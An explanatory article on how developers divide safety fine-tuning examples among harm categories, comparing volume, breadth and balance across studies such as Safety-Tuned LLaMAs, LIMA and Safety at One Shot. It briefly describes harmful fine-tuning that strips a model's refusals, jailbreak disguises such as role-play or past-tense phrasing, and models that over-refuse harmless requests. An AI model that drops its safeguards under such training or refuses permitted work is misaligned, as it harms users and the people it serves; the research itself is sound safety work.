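# Dividing safety fine-tuning data among harm categories: breadth of coverage and volume

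## Safety examples, harm categories and the quantities to be chosen

Safety fine-tuning is the stage of building a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) in which developers teach it to refuse harmful requests. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and usually train it again to follow instructions. At that point, the model will often help with a scam as readily as with a cover letter. Developers then train it a little further on example requests paired with the answers they want, many of which are refusals.

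Each safety example concerns a particular kind of harm, such as fraud or self-harm. Examples cost money because somebody has to write or check them, so a developer who can afford a thousand has to choose how many kinds of harm to cover and how many examples to give each. Researchers disagree about the best choice, though some of the disagreement arises only because their experiments used different lists of harms, starting models or tests.

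### One example, and two ways to train on it

In a mild example from *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025), the user tells the model to outline steps to steal from Starbucks. The model apologizes, declines to help with theft and recommends legal ways of getting what the user wants. The example comes from a set of 2,483 pairs of requests and replies that Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) built for *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They rewrote prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data (a record of people trying to provoke a model into harmful answers) and had a language model write safe replies. Not every pair in the set is a refusal or even concerns a harm, so a reported count of "safety examples" can include pairs such as a request to demonstrate how to cook something and its reply.

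Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the given answer. Write q for the request and r₁, r₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss is the number that training tries to make small, and *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) gives the standard one for safety tuning as the average, over all examples, of

−Σᵢ log P(rᵢ | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

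where P is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the request and the answer so far. If the model gives the first word of the refusal a probability of 0.01, that word adds 4.6 to the loss (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9 it adds about 0.1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring the sum down, and the refusal becomes the likely reply. The first few tokens carry most of the decision. When the same paper counted refusals by Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, across 800 attack prompts, the refusing words came within the first five tokens 478 times and later only twice.

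This formula has no term for harm. It trains the model to imitate a text, but doesn't determine whether the model learns to refuse requests for help with stealing from Starbucks, with any theft or with any crime. The disagreement over how to divide the data is largely about which of these the model learns.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a second answer to the same request, one that the model should not give. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate model to score answers. With r⁺ for the refusal, r⁻ for the harmful answer and P₀ for the probabilities of a frozen reference copy of the model (normally the model as it stood before this training), the loss for one example is

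−log σ( β [ log P(r⁺|q)/P₀(r⁺|q) − log P(r⁻|q)/P₀(r⁻|q) ] )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. At the start P equals P₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the bracket becomes log 4 and, with β at 0.1, the loss drops to 0.63. The pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round have the most influence on each update.

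Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, took their harmful answers from the models they wanted to repair. They ran each model on harmful requests, kept only the requests that it answered unsafely, and paired its answers with safe ones from two other models. A count of these examples is not directly comparable with a count of SFT pairs, because a thousand SFT pairs may include hundreds of requests that the model already refuses. The mix of harms also follows the model's own failures unless the developer corrects for it.

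### What counts as a category

A harm taxonomy is a list of the kinds of request that a developer or researcher treats as harmful. Some lists divide harms much more finely than others. *STAR-1* (2025), a small dataset for reasoning models, has eight categories. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) use 14 in *BeaverTails*. A sister dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, has 19 by the count in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026). Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues labelled the requests in their dataset, Egida, with 27 topics, found some too small to analyse, and merged them all into nine. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) have the longest of these lists, with 44 categories, in *SORRY-Bench*. They pooled the taxonomies of ten earlier datasets and broke up vague entries such as "Illegal Activities", and four authors then reviewed whatever still did not fit until they agreed that nothing was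 missing. At the other extreme, OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports results in four broad groups, and more than half of its safety prompts fall into one, "Illicit".

A claim that a dataset "covers all categories" means little unless it says which list of categories it uses. BeaverTails has 14 categories, including animal abuse and self-harm, but none for malware or hacking, so a developer could fill every one without including any requests for a computer virus. HEx-PHI, a common test set, has 11 categories, including malware but not animal abuse.

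The lists also differ on what counts as harmful. BeaverTails has a category for controversial topics and politics, while STAR-1 put politically controversial requests under "Other" and dropped them because countries treat them differently. Xie and colleagues note that hate speech can be a crime in Germany but is often constitutionally protected in the United States.

Even with an agreed list of harm categories, one request can belong to several. Ji and colleagues let annotators choose more than one category, so their category percentages can add up to more than 100, and they report a correlation of 0.41 between the labels for discrimination and hate speech. Training data for either category will therefore include some examples of the other, even if no one planned it. In several datasets, a language model assigned the labels, so they also contain its mistakes.

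### Volume, breadth and balance

Three quantities describe how a developer has divided a set of safety examples. Volume, N, is the total number of examples. Breadth, K, is the number of categories they cover. Each category c has a share p_c of the total, or N × p_c examples, so a 3% share of 1,000 examples is 30. The shares sum to 1 if every example counts towards only one category.

N depends on what is counted. The larger release of BeaverTails has 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs, but only 99,734 are distinct, because several annotators labelled each pair. These come from 16,851 distinct prompts. Some papers instead give N as a proportion of all the fine-tuning data. Bianchi and colleagues describe theirs as 3%, which is a few hundred examples in their case but would be a few thousand in a training run ten times the size.

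Balance is how evenly the examples fall across the covered categories. A convenient measure is normalized entropy,

−Σ p_c log p_c / log K

which equals 1 when all shares are equal and approaches 0 as one category takes everything. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Benchmarking*, use the same quantity when choosing test items, favouring candidates that raise it. The table works it out for two ways of splitting 1,000 examples over four categories.

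| Category | Even split | −p log p | Skewed split | −p log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 250 | 0.347 | 700 | 0.250 |
| Hate speech | 250 | 0.347 | 200 | 0.322 |
| Malware | 250 | 0.347 | 70 | 0.186 |
| Self-harm | 250 | 0.347 | 30 | 0.105 |
| Sum | 1,000 | 1.386 | 1,000 | 0.863 |
| Sum divided by log 4 | | 1.00 | | 0.62 |

The figure would still be 0.62 if fraud had the 30 examples and self-harm the 700, so a developer cannot tell from it which harm has too few examples. It also does not measure volume, since four examples, one per category, score 1. The score depends on what K stands for. A set that splits evenly between fraud and hate speech and ignores the other two categories scores 1 if K is the number of categories covered, and 0.5 if K is the number on the list, which is how Zhu and colleagues define it. Evenness also depends on how finely the list divides harms. If a finer list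 divides "fraud" into ten kinds and leaves "self-harm" whole, the even split in the table gives each kind of fraud about 25 examples and self-harm 250.

Suppose a researcher compares four categories with twenty to see whether breadth helps. The researcher can hold the total N at 1,000, which cuts each category from 250 examples to 50, or hold each category at 250, which raises N to 5,000. The two experiments can easily give opposite answers. With N fixed, the wider set may do worse on fraud simply because it has a fifth as many fraud examples, and gains elsewhere have to outweigh that loss. With category size fixed, the wider set has five times the data, so any improvement may have nothing to do with variety. Separating the two effects takes a third run, with 5,000 examples on the original four categories. Many of the disagreements in this literature depend on which quantity the experimenters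 held fixed, and a paper's summary does not always state this clearly.

### Where the training starts

The same thousand safety examples have different effects on different models. Bianchi and colleagues started with LLaMA, an early Meta model without safety training, and mixed their examples into its ordinary instruction data, so the model had to learn to refuse almost entirely from those examples.

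Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues instead started with finished chat models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 in sizes from 7 to 72 billion parameters. These models had already been through safety training and refuse most plainly worded harmful requests. The extra examples were meant to close particular gaps, mainly vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a harmful request past a model's refusals.

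In a third kind of experiment, the model is already safe and someone then tunes it for another purpose, such as answering customers' questions. This tuning can weaken the model's refusals even when the new data are harmless, so safety examples are included to preserve them. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses this setting, with harmful requests in 11 categories and short refusals that Llama 2 7B Chat wrote before the further tuning. Pham and colleagues describe the same aim, but the model they cite for their main experiment is Llama 2 7B, not the chat version, so their results are closer to those of Bianchi and colleagues than their title suggests.

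The number of safety examples a model needs depends heavily on its starting point, as a side experiment by Pham and colleagues shows. They added 50 randomly chosen safety examples to the tuning data of several models and scored the answers for harm on a scale from 0 to 4. Base Llama 3 scored 2.09, and the Instruct version, which had already had safety training, scored 1.28. With 100 examples, the scores fell to 1.80 and 0.83.

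Experiments on preserving safety also need a control run with no safety examples, because further tuning does not always make a model less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tuned four chat models on ordinary tasks. After training on school mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 1B gave harmful answers 11% of the time, up from 9%, while Qwen 3 4B gave them 8% of the time, down from 27%. If the Qwen run had included safety examples, the researchers would probably have attributed the drop to them.

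### How researchers count failures

The basic measure is the harmful response rate, the share of a model's replies to a fixed list of harmful requests that a judge marks as harmful. Xie and colleagues mark whether the model fulfilled the request, so a reply that gives substantial help counts as a safety failure even if it opens with a warning about ethics. Attack success rate is the same share when the tester has disguised the requests, for instance by wrapping them in a role-play or putting them in the past tense. Some papers call both measures attack success rate. The harm score of Pham and colleagues grades severity, so a score that halves could mean half as many harmful answers or the same number of milder ones.

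A model that refuses everything gets a perfect result on all of these, as Xie and colleagues note of their own benchmark. The third measure is therefore over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The usual test requests sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds ordinary harmless requests as a sanity check. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of models, found that a model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts carries almost no information about how often it complies with adversarial ones, so one measure can't replace the other.

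Five test sets recur in the studies of safety data:

| Test set | What it contains | Harm categories |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 500 harmful instructions that an uncensored model wrote, all phrased as commands | None given |
| BeaverTails (evaluation part) | 700 harmful prompts | 14 |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 harmful instructions, ten per category | 44 |
| HEx-PHI | 330 harmful instructions from existing datasets, which models and human experts revised | 11 |
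| XSTest | 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast | Not sorted by harm; the safe prompts test over-refusal |

Xie and colleagues gave every category in SORRY-Bench ten prompts because earlier datasets over-sampled some harms. With so few prompts, one changed answer moves a category's fulfillment rate by ten percentage points. Scores from different benchmarks are also not comparable. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 fulfilled 67% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, while Xie and colleagues list published rates for the same model of 46% on HarmBench and 20% on SALAD-Bench.

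The judge is nearly always another language model, and it can make mistakes. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues had people check 1,000 verdicts by Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier. Excluding cases the people marked as uncertain, it agreed with them 78% of the time, close to the 75% rate at which the human raters agreed with each other. Xie and colleagues compared judges using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance (100 is perfect). A small Mistral model they had trained on human verdicts scored 81, GPT-4o scored 79 without special training, and the older Llama Guard 2 scored 39, about the same as a search for stock refusal phrases. Llama Guard 2 scored lower partly because it looks for harmful content, whereas the human raters had marked whether the model being judged did what the user asked.

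*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* takes a majority vote of three judges, which helps if they make different mistakes but helps less when the answers are strange. For example, some of the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned on multiple-choice questions replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard 3 marked many of those letters unsafe. The choice of test set can also reverse a result. After tuning on the mathematics problems, their Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on prompts from BeaverTails.

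## The view that a few hundred examples are enough

One view is that a few hundred safety examples are enough, and that it hardly matters how a developer divides them among harms. A model's pretraining text includes criminal codes, reports of fraud trials, forum rules and long arguments about hate speech, so the model can probably already tell a request for a phishing email from a request for a cover letter, but it treats both as tasks to complete. Fine-tuning then only has to teach it to refuse the requests it can already recognize as harmful. If this is right, an example about stealing from Starbucks teaches the model very little about theft and mostly teaches it to refuse harmful requests in general. The model should then also refuse requests about malware or self-harm, even if the data contain none.

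Bianchi and colleagues found signs of this gap between recognizing harm and refusing it. They presented hateful or controversial claims to their models both as questions about the model's opinion and as instructions to argue for the claim. When they asked whether violence against women is a migrants' issue, the models tended to disagree, including one trained without safety data. But that same model tended to comply when they told it to write a reason why violence against women is a migrants' issue.

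### LIMA and its 13 safety prompts

The general form of the argument comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*. Their "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which style to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

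Only 13 of the 1,000 prompts were at all toxic or malicious. For these, the researchers wrote answers that refused all or part of the request and explained why. They then tested the finished model, also called LIMA, on 30 sensitive prompts, and it responded safely to 80% of them. For example, it refused to give out a celebrity's address. It responded safely to six of the ten prompts with malicious intent, and therefore to 18 of the other 20. It did worse when the user only implied the malicious intent.

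Zhou and colleagues did not run the 30 prompts on a version of the model trained without the 13 examples, so it is unclear whether the examples were responsible for the safe responses. If they were, that is a large effect from so few examples. Its size is also uncertain, because six out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) trained four newer and smaller base models on the LIMA data and counted how often they refused harmful requests. After training on LIMA alone, the models refused 25% to 41% of these requests, compared with 19% to 38% after training on a sample of Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with answers written by a language model. So LIMA's 13 safety examples seem to have done little for models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. A 65-billion-parameter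 model may learn more from them, and a "safe" answer is easier to give than an outright refusal. Even so, LIMA's 80% is weak evidence for how few safety examples are enough.

### Refusals without the requests

The main experiment by An and colleagues is much better evidence for the view. They deleted the requests from the training data and trained the model only on answers, each after a marker showing that the assistant was speaking. The model therefore could not learn from this data which requests go with which answers. If it then refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, it must have relied on earlier training to connect them.

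They took 1,000 ordinary answers, added 100, 200 or 500 refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset, and trained for ten passes over the data. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same examples with the requests left in. They tested each model on four sets of harmful requests and on XSTest's harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A larger Llama model classified each reply as a refusal or as compliance, and replies that opened with a warning but then helped counted as compliance. The figures below are averages over all twelve combinations of four models and three sources of ordinary data (Alpaca, LIMA and the human-written Dolly).

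| Refusals added to 1,000 ordinary examples | Harmful requests refused (trained with requests) | Harmful requests refused (answers only) | Harmless lookalikes refused (trained with requests) | Harmless lookalikes refused (answers only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 29% | 7% | 10% |
| 100 | 78% | 46% | 15% | 14% |
| 200 | 82% | 52% | 18% | 18% |
| 500 | 85% | 60% | 19% | 19% |

After training on 500 refusals without the requests that prompted them, the models refused 60% of harmful requests and 19% of harmless requests that resembled them. Had they learned only to refuse, they would have refused both at about the same rate. Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, did best, refusing 88% of harmful requests when trained with Alpaca answers. In the same setting, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma refused only 45%, compared with 90% when its training data included the requests, so the smaller model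 seems to have been less able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones before fine-tuning.

An and colleagues also tested this without training. They gave base models a prompt containing four sample answers, one of them a refusal, without the requests they answered. The models handled unsafe requests about as well as when the prompt included those requests. However, the prompt also included an explicit instruction not to produce harmful or illegal content, so the refusal alone does not account for the result.

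The fine-tuning result also has a weakness, because the refusals named the rule the request would break. A refusal to help with "illegal activities such as theft" reveals a good deal about the missing request. The models may have learned a list of forbidden subjects from these answers, and such a list has gaps that a general notion of harm might not have.

When the requests are present, 100 examples produce most of the effect. The average refusal rate rises from 25% to 78%, and another 400 examples add only seven points. Individual runs are noisy, though. Mistral 7B with Dolly data refused 87% of harmful requests after 100 examples, 67% after 200 and 87% again after 500. Refusal rates also vary widely between tests. With 500 examples, the models refused 97% of AdvBench's commands but only 72% of the more varied requests in HarmBench, so a developer who tested on AdvBench alone could reasonably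 conclude that the models needed no more safety training.

### How harm falls as examples are added

People usually cite Bianchi and colleagues for the claim that a few hundred examples are enough. They started with 20,000 Alpaca instructions and added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. They trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones.

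Without safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harm scores began to fall with 100 safety examples. With 500 to 1,000, the models were much less harmful on tests covering malicious instructions, hate speech and controversial topics, and the larger LLaMA and Falcon showed similar results. The extra data did not measurably reduce ability. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, LLaMA 7B scored 77.16 without safety data and 77.09 with 2,000 examples.

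With 2,000 examples, however, the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few harmless examples of this kind to teach the model when not to refuse. Whatever the cause, this result is a second argument for using only a few hundred examples, because beyond some point more refusals make the model worse.

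They did not claim to have made the models safe. They tested only direct requests and expected skilled attackers to get past the training. They also did not know whether a larger model would need more examples or fewer. One of their side experiments suggests that the models learned something narrower than "refuse what is harmful", because a change of grammar weakened the refusal. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained on instructions.

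Pham and colleagues repeated the experiment with more of the small safety-set sizes. They used LLaMA 2 7B, 20,000 Alpaca instructions, three passes over the data and random draws from the same safety dataset. They repeated each draw ten times, which matters because a random set of 50 examples can be unusually good or bad. The harm score comes from the BeaverTails test prompts, and the attack success rate from SALAD-Bench, with a different model as judge.

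| Safety examples | Harm score (0 to 4) | Fall in score per 100 examples added | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | | about 58% |
| 50 | 2.16 | 0.42 | 51% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 0.64 | 39% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 0.72 | 27% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 14% |
| 350 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 7% |

The model improves slowly at first, then quickly, then very little. The first 50 examples improve it less than the next 50, and those improve it less than the 50 after that. By 250 examples it has made 79% of the improvement it makes by 1,000, and by 500 it has made 96%. It is therefore fair to say that a few hundred examples are enough on this curve, though a few dozen are not.

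The slow start probably has to do with how a model produces text. Bianchi and colleagues generated replies with very little randomness, so the model nearly always chose the most likely next word, and Pham and colleagues may well have done the same. If the safety examples raise the chance of opening with "Sorry" from 1% to 30% while "Sure" stays at 60%, the loss falls a long way but the reply still opens with "Sure". A little more training makes "Sorry" more likely than "Sure", and the reply changes completely. This happens at different points in training for different requests, so the average score falls slowly at first and then quickly.

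Results vary most between random draws at 150 examples, where the interval (95% or similar) is 0.11 either side of the mean. At 1,000 examples, it narrows to 0.03 either side.

The choice of examples therefore matters most in the steep middle of the curve, which is also where Pham and colleagues' more careful selection methods helped most.

The flat end of the curve is harder to interpret. Both papers used a harm score from the same model. Bianchi and colleagues had trained it only on red-team conversations, and noticed that it also rated ordinary helpful answers as harmful, so some of the remaining 0.57 may be the judge's error. The attack success rate, from a different judge, flattens in the same region, so the shape of the curve is probably real. Pham and colleagues also found that over-refusal kept rising as they added examples.

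### A few hundred out of how many

The two experiments gave different results for 100 examples. That number brought the refusal rate most of the way to its final level in An and colleagues' tests, but produced only 29% of the eventual improvement in Pham and colleagues' tests.

The amount of other data is a likely reason for the gap. A hundred examples are 9% of An and colleagues' training set and 0.5% of Pham and colleagues'. Training adjusts a model once per batch of examples. Pham and colleagues used batches of 128, so with 100 safety examples among 20,100, the average batch contained 0.6 of them and about half the batches had none. An and colleagues' batches of 64 contained nearly six on average. An and colleagues also trained on each example ten times, while Pham and colleagues did so three times. The models and tests differed as well, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from dilution.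 Still, the fact that 500 safety examples were enough for 20,000 ordinary ones doesn't mean they will be enough for two million.

The kind of ordinary data matters too. With 100 safety examples, An and colleagues' models refused 85% of harmful requests on average if the other data came from Dolly, and 67% if it came from LIMA. Using 500 safety examples raised the LIMA figure only to 74%, still below what the Dolly models reached with 100.

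Over-refusal does not simply rise with the share of safety data either. Refusals made up a third of An and colleagues' largest mixtures, yet the models trained on them refused only 19% of harmless XSTest prompts. The share was 9% in Bianchi and colleagues' largest mixture, and the model answered more than half the prompts overcautiously. An and colleagues' newer base models may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but the two papers also used different versions of the test and judged the answers differently.

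### One example after harmful fine-tuning

The smallest number of safety examples used in this literature is one. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) took chat models that already refused harmful requests and trained them on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then trained each damaged model for ten passes on a single refusal, which answered "How can I bypass system security checks?" with two short sentences declining to help. The table gives the attack success rate at each stage.

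| Model | Before | After harmful training | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair worked equally well after 1,000 harmful examples, and it left the models' scores on ordinary tasks almost unchanged. It also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, where the repair used ten examples instead of one because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten.

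Zhang and colleagues used an algorithm to choose the single example from 256 candidates in 11 harm categories. It searched for the one that would bring the damaged model's behaviour closest to that of the original safe model while preserving its new skills. When they tried other examples on a damaged Llama 2 7B Chat, the results varied with the subject. One refusal about illegal activity cut attack success from 95.2% to 0.6%, one about hate and violence cut it to 12.4%, and one about malware cut it to 16.4%. A general refusal, such as one about security checks, cut it to zero. Even the least effective example removed most of the damage across all the harms in the test, which is strong evidence that refusal can return in many categories at once.

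To explain this, Zhang and colleagues looked at the gradient, the direction in which training on an example pushes the model's weights. They broke the gradient for each weight matrix into separate directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, and calculated how much of the total the strongest k account for:

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

With k at 20, out of thousands of possible directions, the result was 0.86 for Llama 2 and 0.95 for Qwen. That is not very surprising, because an example of n tokens can't produce more than n directions in a weight matrix, and the example here was very short. The other comparison is more informative. The directions from one general refusal overlapped heavily with those from all 256 candidates together, scoring between 0.75 and 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. Refusals on different subjects push the weights largely the same way,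 at least in a model that has already learned to refuse.

The result is weak evidence about how many examples a new model needs, because all the models that Zhang and colleagues repaired had already been through safety training, perhaps on a great many examples. Harmful fine-tuning seems to have suppressed what they learned there without erasing it, and the repair pushed the weights back in roughly the opposite direction. Consistent with this, each model ended near where it had been before the harmful fine-tuning. Llama returned to almost perfect refusal, while Mistral and Qwen stopped at harmful-response rates of 16.4% and 10.0%, a little better than their original rates. If one refusal example could teach a model from scratch to recognize and decline harmful requests, it should have taken Mistral to zero as well.

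Instilling refusal means teaching a model to connect harm with refusal when it doesn't already do so. Fifty examples had little effect on Pham and colleagues' LLaMA 2, which had no safety training. Comparing this with Zhang and colleagues' result is not quite fair, because Pham and colleagues mixed their 50 examples with 20,000 ordinary instructions, while Zhang and colleagues trained on one example alone. A fair test would give a base model some ordinary instruction training and then ten passes over a single refusal. It would also need to check for over-refusal, which is not among the measures Zhang and colleagues list. A model trained for ten passes to decline to discuss security checks might also decline to help someone who has forgotten a password.

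### The same pool, and no scores by category

Most of the safety data in these studies go back to one source, Anthropic's red-teaming record, so their findings are less independent than they look. Bianchi and colleagues drew a random set of examples from the record, and Pham and colleagues and An and colleagues both took their safety examples from that set. Zhang and colleagues took most of their 256 candidates directly from the record. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also built its training sets from Bianchi and colleagues' data.

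A random draw from this pool has roughly the same mix of harms as the pool. A few hundred examples may therefore have been enough partly because they already covered many kinds of harm. None of these experiments tested whether a model trained on 500 examples about fraud alone would refuse to write malware, as the view predicts. *STAR-1* can't answer this question either, because its 1,000 examples were deliberately spread over eight categories.

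The volume curves also give one score for all harms together. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not label their test instructions by target group and so could not tell whether the models remained more harmful on some kinds of instruction than on others. Pham and colleagues' test prompts have category labels, but their curve averages across the categories. If the 14 BeaverTails categories have equal numbers of prompts, a final score of 0.57 could mean that every category scores 0.57, or that twelve score zero and the other two score 4, the worst possible score. The flat end of the curve looks the same in both cases, although a developer would be fairly comfortable releasing the first model and should not release the second.

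## The view that examples should be spread across categories

Suppose a developer has 300 safety examples about fraud and ten about self-harm, and can pay for one more. On this view, the new example should be about self-harm. The existing fraud examples already cover most of the ways people ask for help with fraud, so another would change the model little. An eleventh example about self-harm may well contain a kind of request that is new to the model. A fixed number of examples is therefore most useful when divided equally among the categories.

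The argument relies on diminishing returns within each category. Suppose the model's failure rate in a category depends only on the number of examples there, and each added example lowers it by less than the one before. If one category has more examples than another, moving an example from the larger to the smaller prevents more failures than it causes, until the two are about equal. The table shows the effect for 1,000 examples, using an invented failure rate that starts at 80% in each category and halves with every 100 examples.

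| Category | Even split | Failure rate | Skewed split | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 250 | 14% | 700 | 1% |
| Hate speech | 250 | 14% | 200 | 20% |
| Malware | 250 | 14% | 70 | 49% |
| Self-harm | 250 | 14% | 30 | 65% |
| Average | | 14% | | 34% |

Here, balancing the data cuts the average failure rate by more than half without adding any training examples. But the calculation assumes that an example about fraud teaches the model nothing about malware. If refusal transferred completely between categories, the two splits would do equally well because both total 1,000 examples. The calculation also weights every category equally, but a developer who worries more about malware than insults has reason to choose an uneven split.

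The view also assumes, less obviously, that returns diminish from the first example. When Pham and colleagues added randomly chosen safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions, the first 50 improved the model less than the next 50 did. If single categories have the same slow start, a developer can spread the data too thinly. Dividing 1,000 examples among the 44 categories of SORRY-Bench gives each about 23, which might be too few to change many replies.

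Much of the support for spreading examples across categories rests on analogy with other kinds of training. Pham and colleagues cite work in which models trained on more varied instructions did better on unfamiliar tasks, and *STAR-1* gives a similar reason for its design. Direct evidence from safety data is more limited, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues interpret theirs as favouring volume over variety.

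### Choosing examples by category and by type of reply

Pham and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the same number of examples. They drew on Bianchi and colleagues' 2,483 pairs. Because the pairs have no category labels, Pham and colleagues had a language model assign one or more harm categories to each, using definitions from earlier work on BeaverTails. They then selected between 50 and 1,000 pairs with each method.

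Stratified sampling draws the same number of pairs at random from each category. Prototypical sampling also takes the same number from each, but it picks the most typical ones. It uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. With E(d) for the embedding of example d, and D_c for the set of examples in category c, the centre (or centroid) of the category is the average

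v_c = (1/|D_c|) Σ E(d), summed over every d in D_c

and each example gets a score for how closely its embedding points in the same direction as that centre:

s(c, d) = E(d) · v_c / (‖E(d)‖ ‖v_c‖)

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. The method keeps the k highest-scoring examples in each category.

Another method, Cossim, needs no labels on the safety data. It takes examples from BeaverTails that have exactly one category label and computes each candidate's average similarity to the examples in each category. It then assigns each candidate to the category with the highest average and again keeps the top k per category.

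The pool also mixes different types of request and reply. Pham and colleagues used WildGuard, a safety classifier, to sort the pairs into four types:

| Type | Request | Reply | Example from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Harmful | Refusal | Steps to steal from Starbucks, declined |
| T2 | Harmful | Safe answer | Religions with customs that others find intolerable, answered with a plea for respect |
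| T3 | Harmless | Refusal | The laws on store robbery in Kentucky, answered with a warning that robbery is a crime |
| T4 | Harmless | Safe answer | How to cook something, answered with a question about the dish |

They trained on 50 random examples of one type at a time and repeated this ten times. Training on T1 reduced harmful answers most, and helpfulness stayed about the same for all four types. They therefore added a version of each sampling method that draws only from T1.

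The advantage of T1 also appeared in a different pool. The researchers took about 3,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails and had GPT-4o mini replace the harmful answers with refusals, for about $0.70. Models trained on the resulting pairs had lower attack success rates, at every size tested, than models trained on a random selection of the safe pairs already in BeaverTails.

### How much balance added

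The table shows harm scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, for the BeaverTails test prompts by number of safety examples. With no safety examples, the model scored 2.37. The random and stratified rows are averages over several draws. The prototypical and Cossim methods always pick the same examples, so their scores are not averaged this way.

| Sampling method | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 350 | 500 | 1,000 |
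|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.16 | 1.84 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Stratified | 2.13 | 1.82 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Stratified, T1 only | 2.07 | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Prototypical | 2.06 | 1.52 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Cossim, T1 only | 2.06 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Pham and colleagues conclude that category diversity is crucial for handling unfamiliar harmful requests. Their strongest evidence for stratified sampling is at 150 examples, where it scored 1.32 ± 0.06 against 1.48 ± 0.11 for random sampling (lower is better). The difference of 0.16 is slightly larger than the combined uncertainty of the two averages, which is about 0.13 if the errors are independent. The difference is borderline at 1,000 examples, zero at 500, and could easily be chance at the other sizes. Stratified sampling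 never scored worse than random sampling on this test, so it probably has a real but small advantage.

Going from 150 to 250 random examples lowered the score by 0.53, over three times as much as balancing 150 examples did. At that rate, balancing 150 examples helps about as much as adding 30 random ones. Balancing is the better choice if labelling the whole pool costs less than writing 30 examples, which is probably true when a language model does the labelling.

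The attack success rates on SALAD-Bench are similar. Stratified sampling brought the rate to 23.4% at 150 examples, compared with 27.4% for random sampling, but at 350 examples the rate was very slightly lower with random sampling.

These results are mostly evidence about balance rather than breadth, because random draws from this pool already cover many harms. If a category makes up 2% of the pool, a random draw of 50 examples misses it about 36% of the time, a draw of 150 misses it about 5% of the time, and a draw of 500 almost never does. So at most sizes the comparison is between uneven and even coverage of much the same categories. A test of breadth would compare, for example, 150 examples about fraud and hate speech with 150 spread across all the categories.

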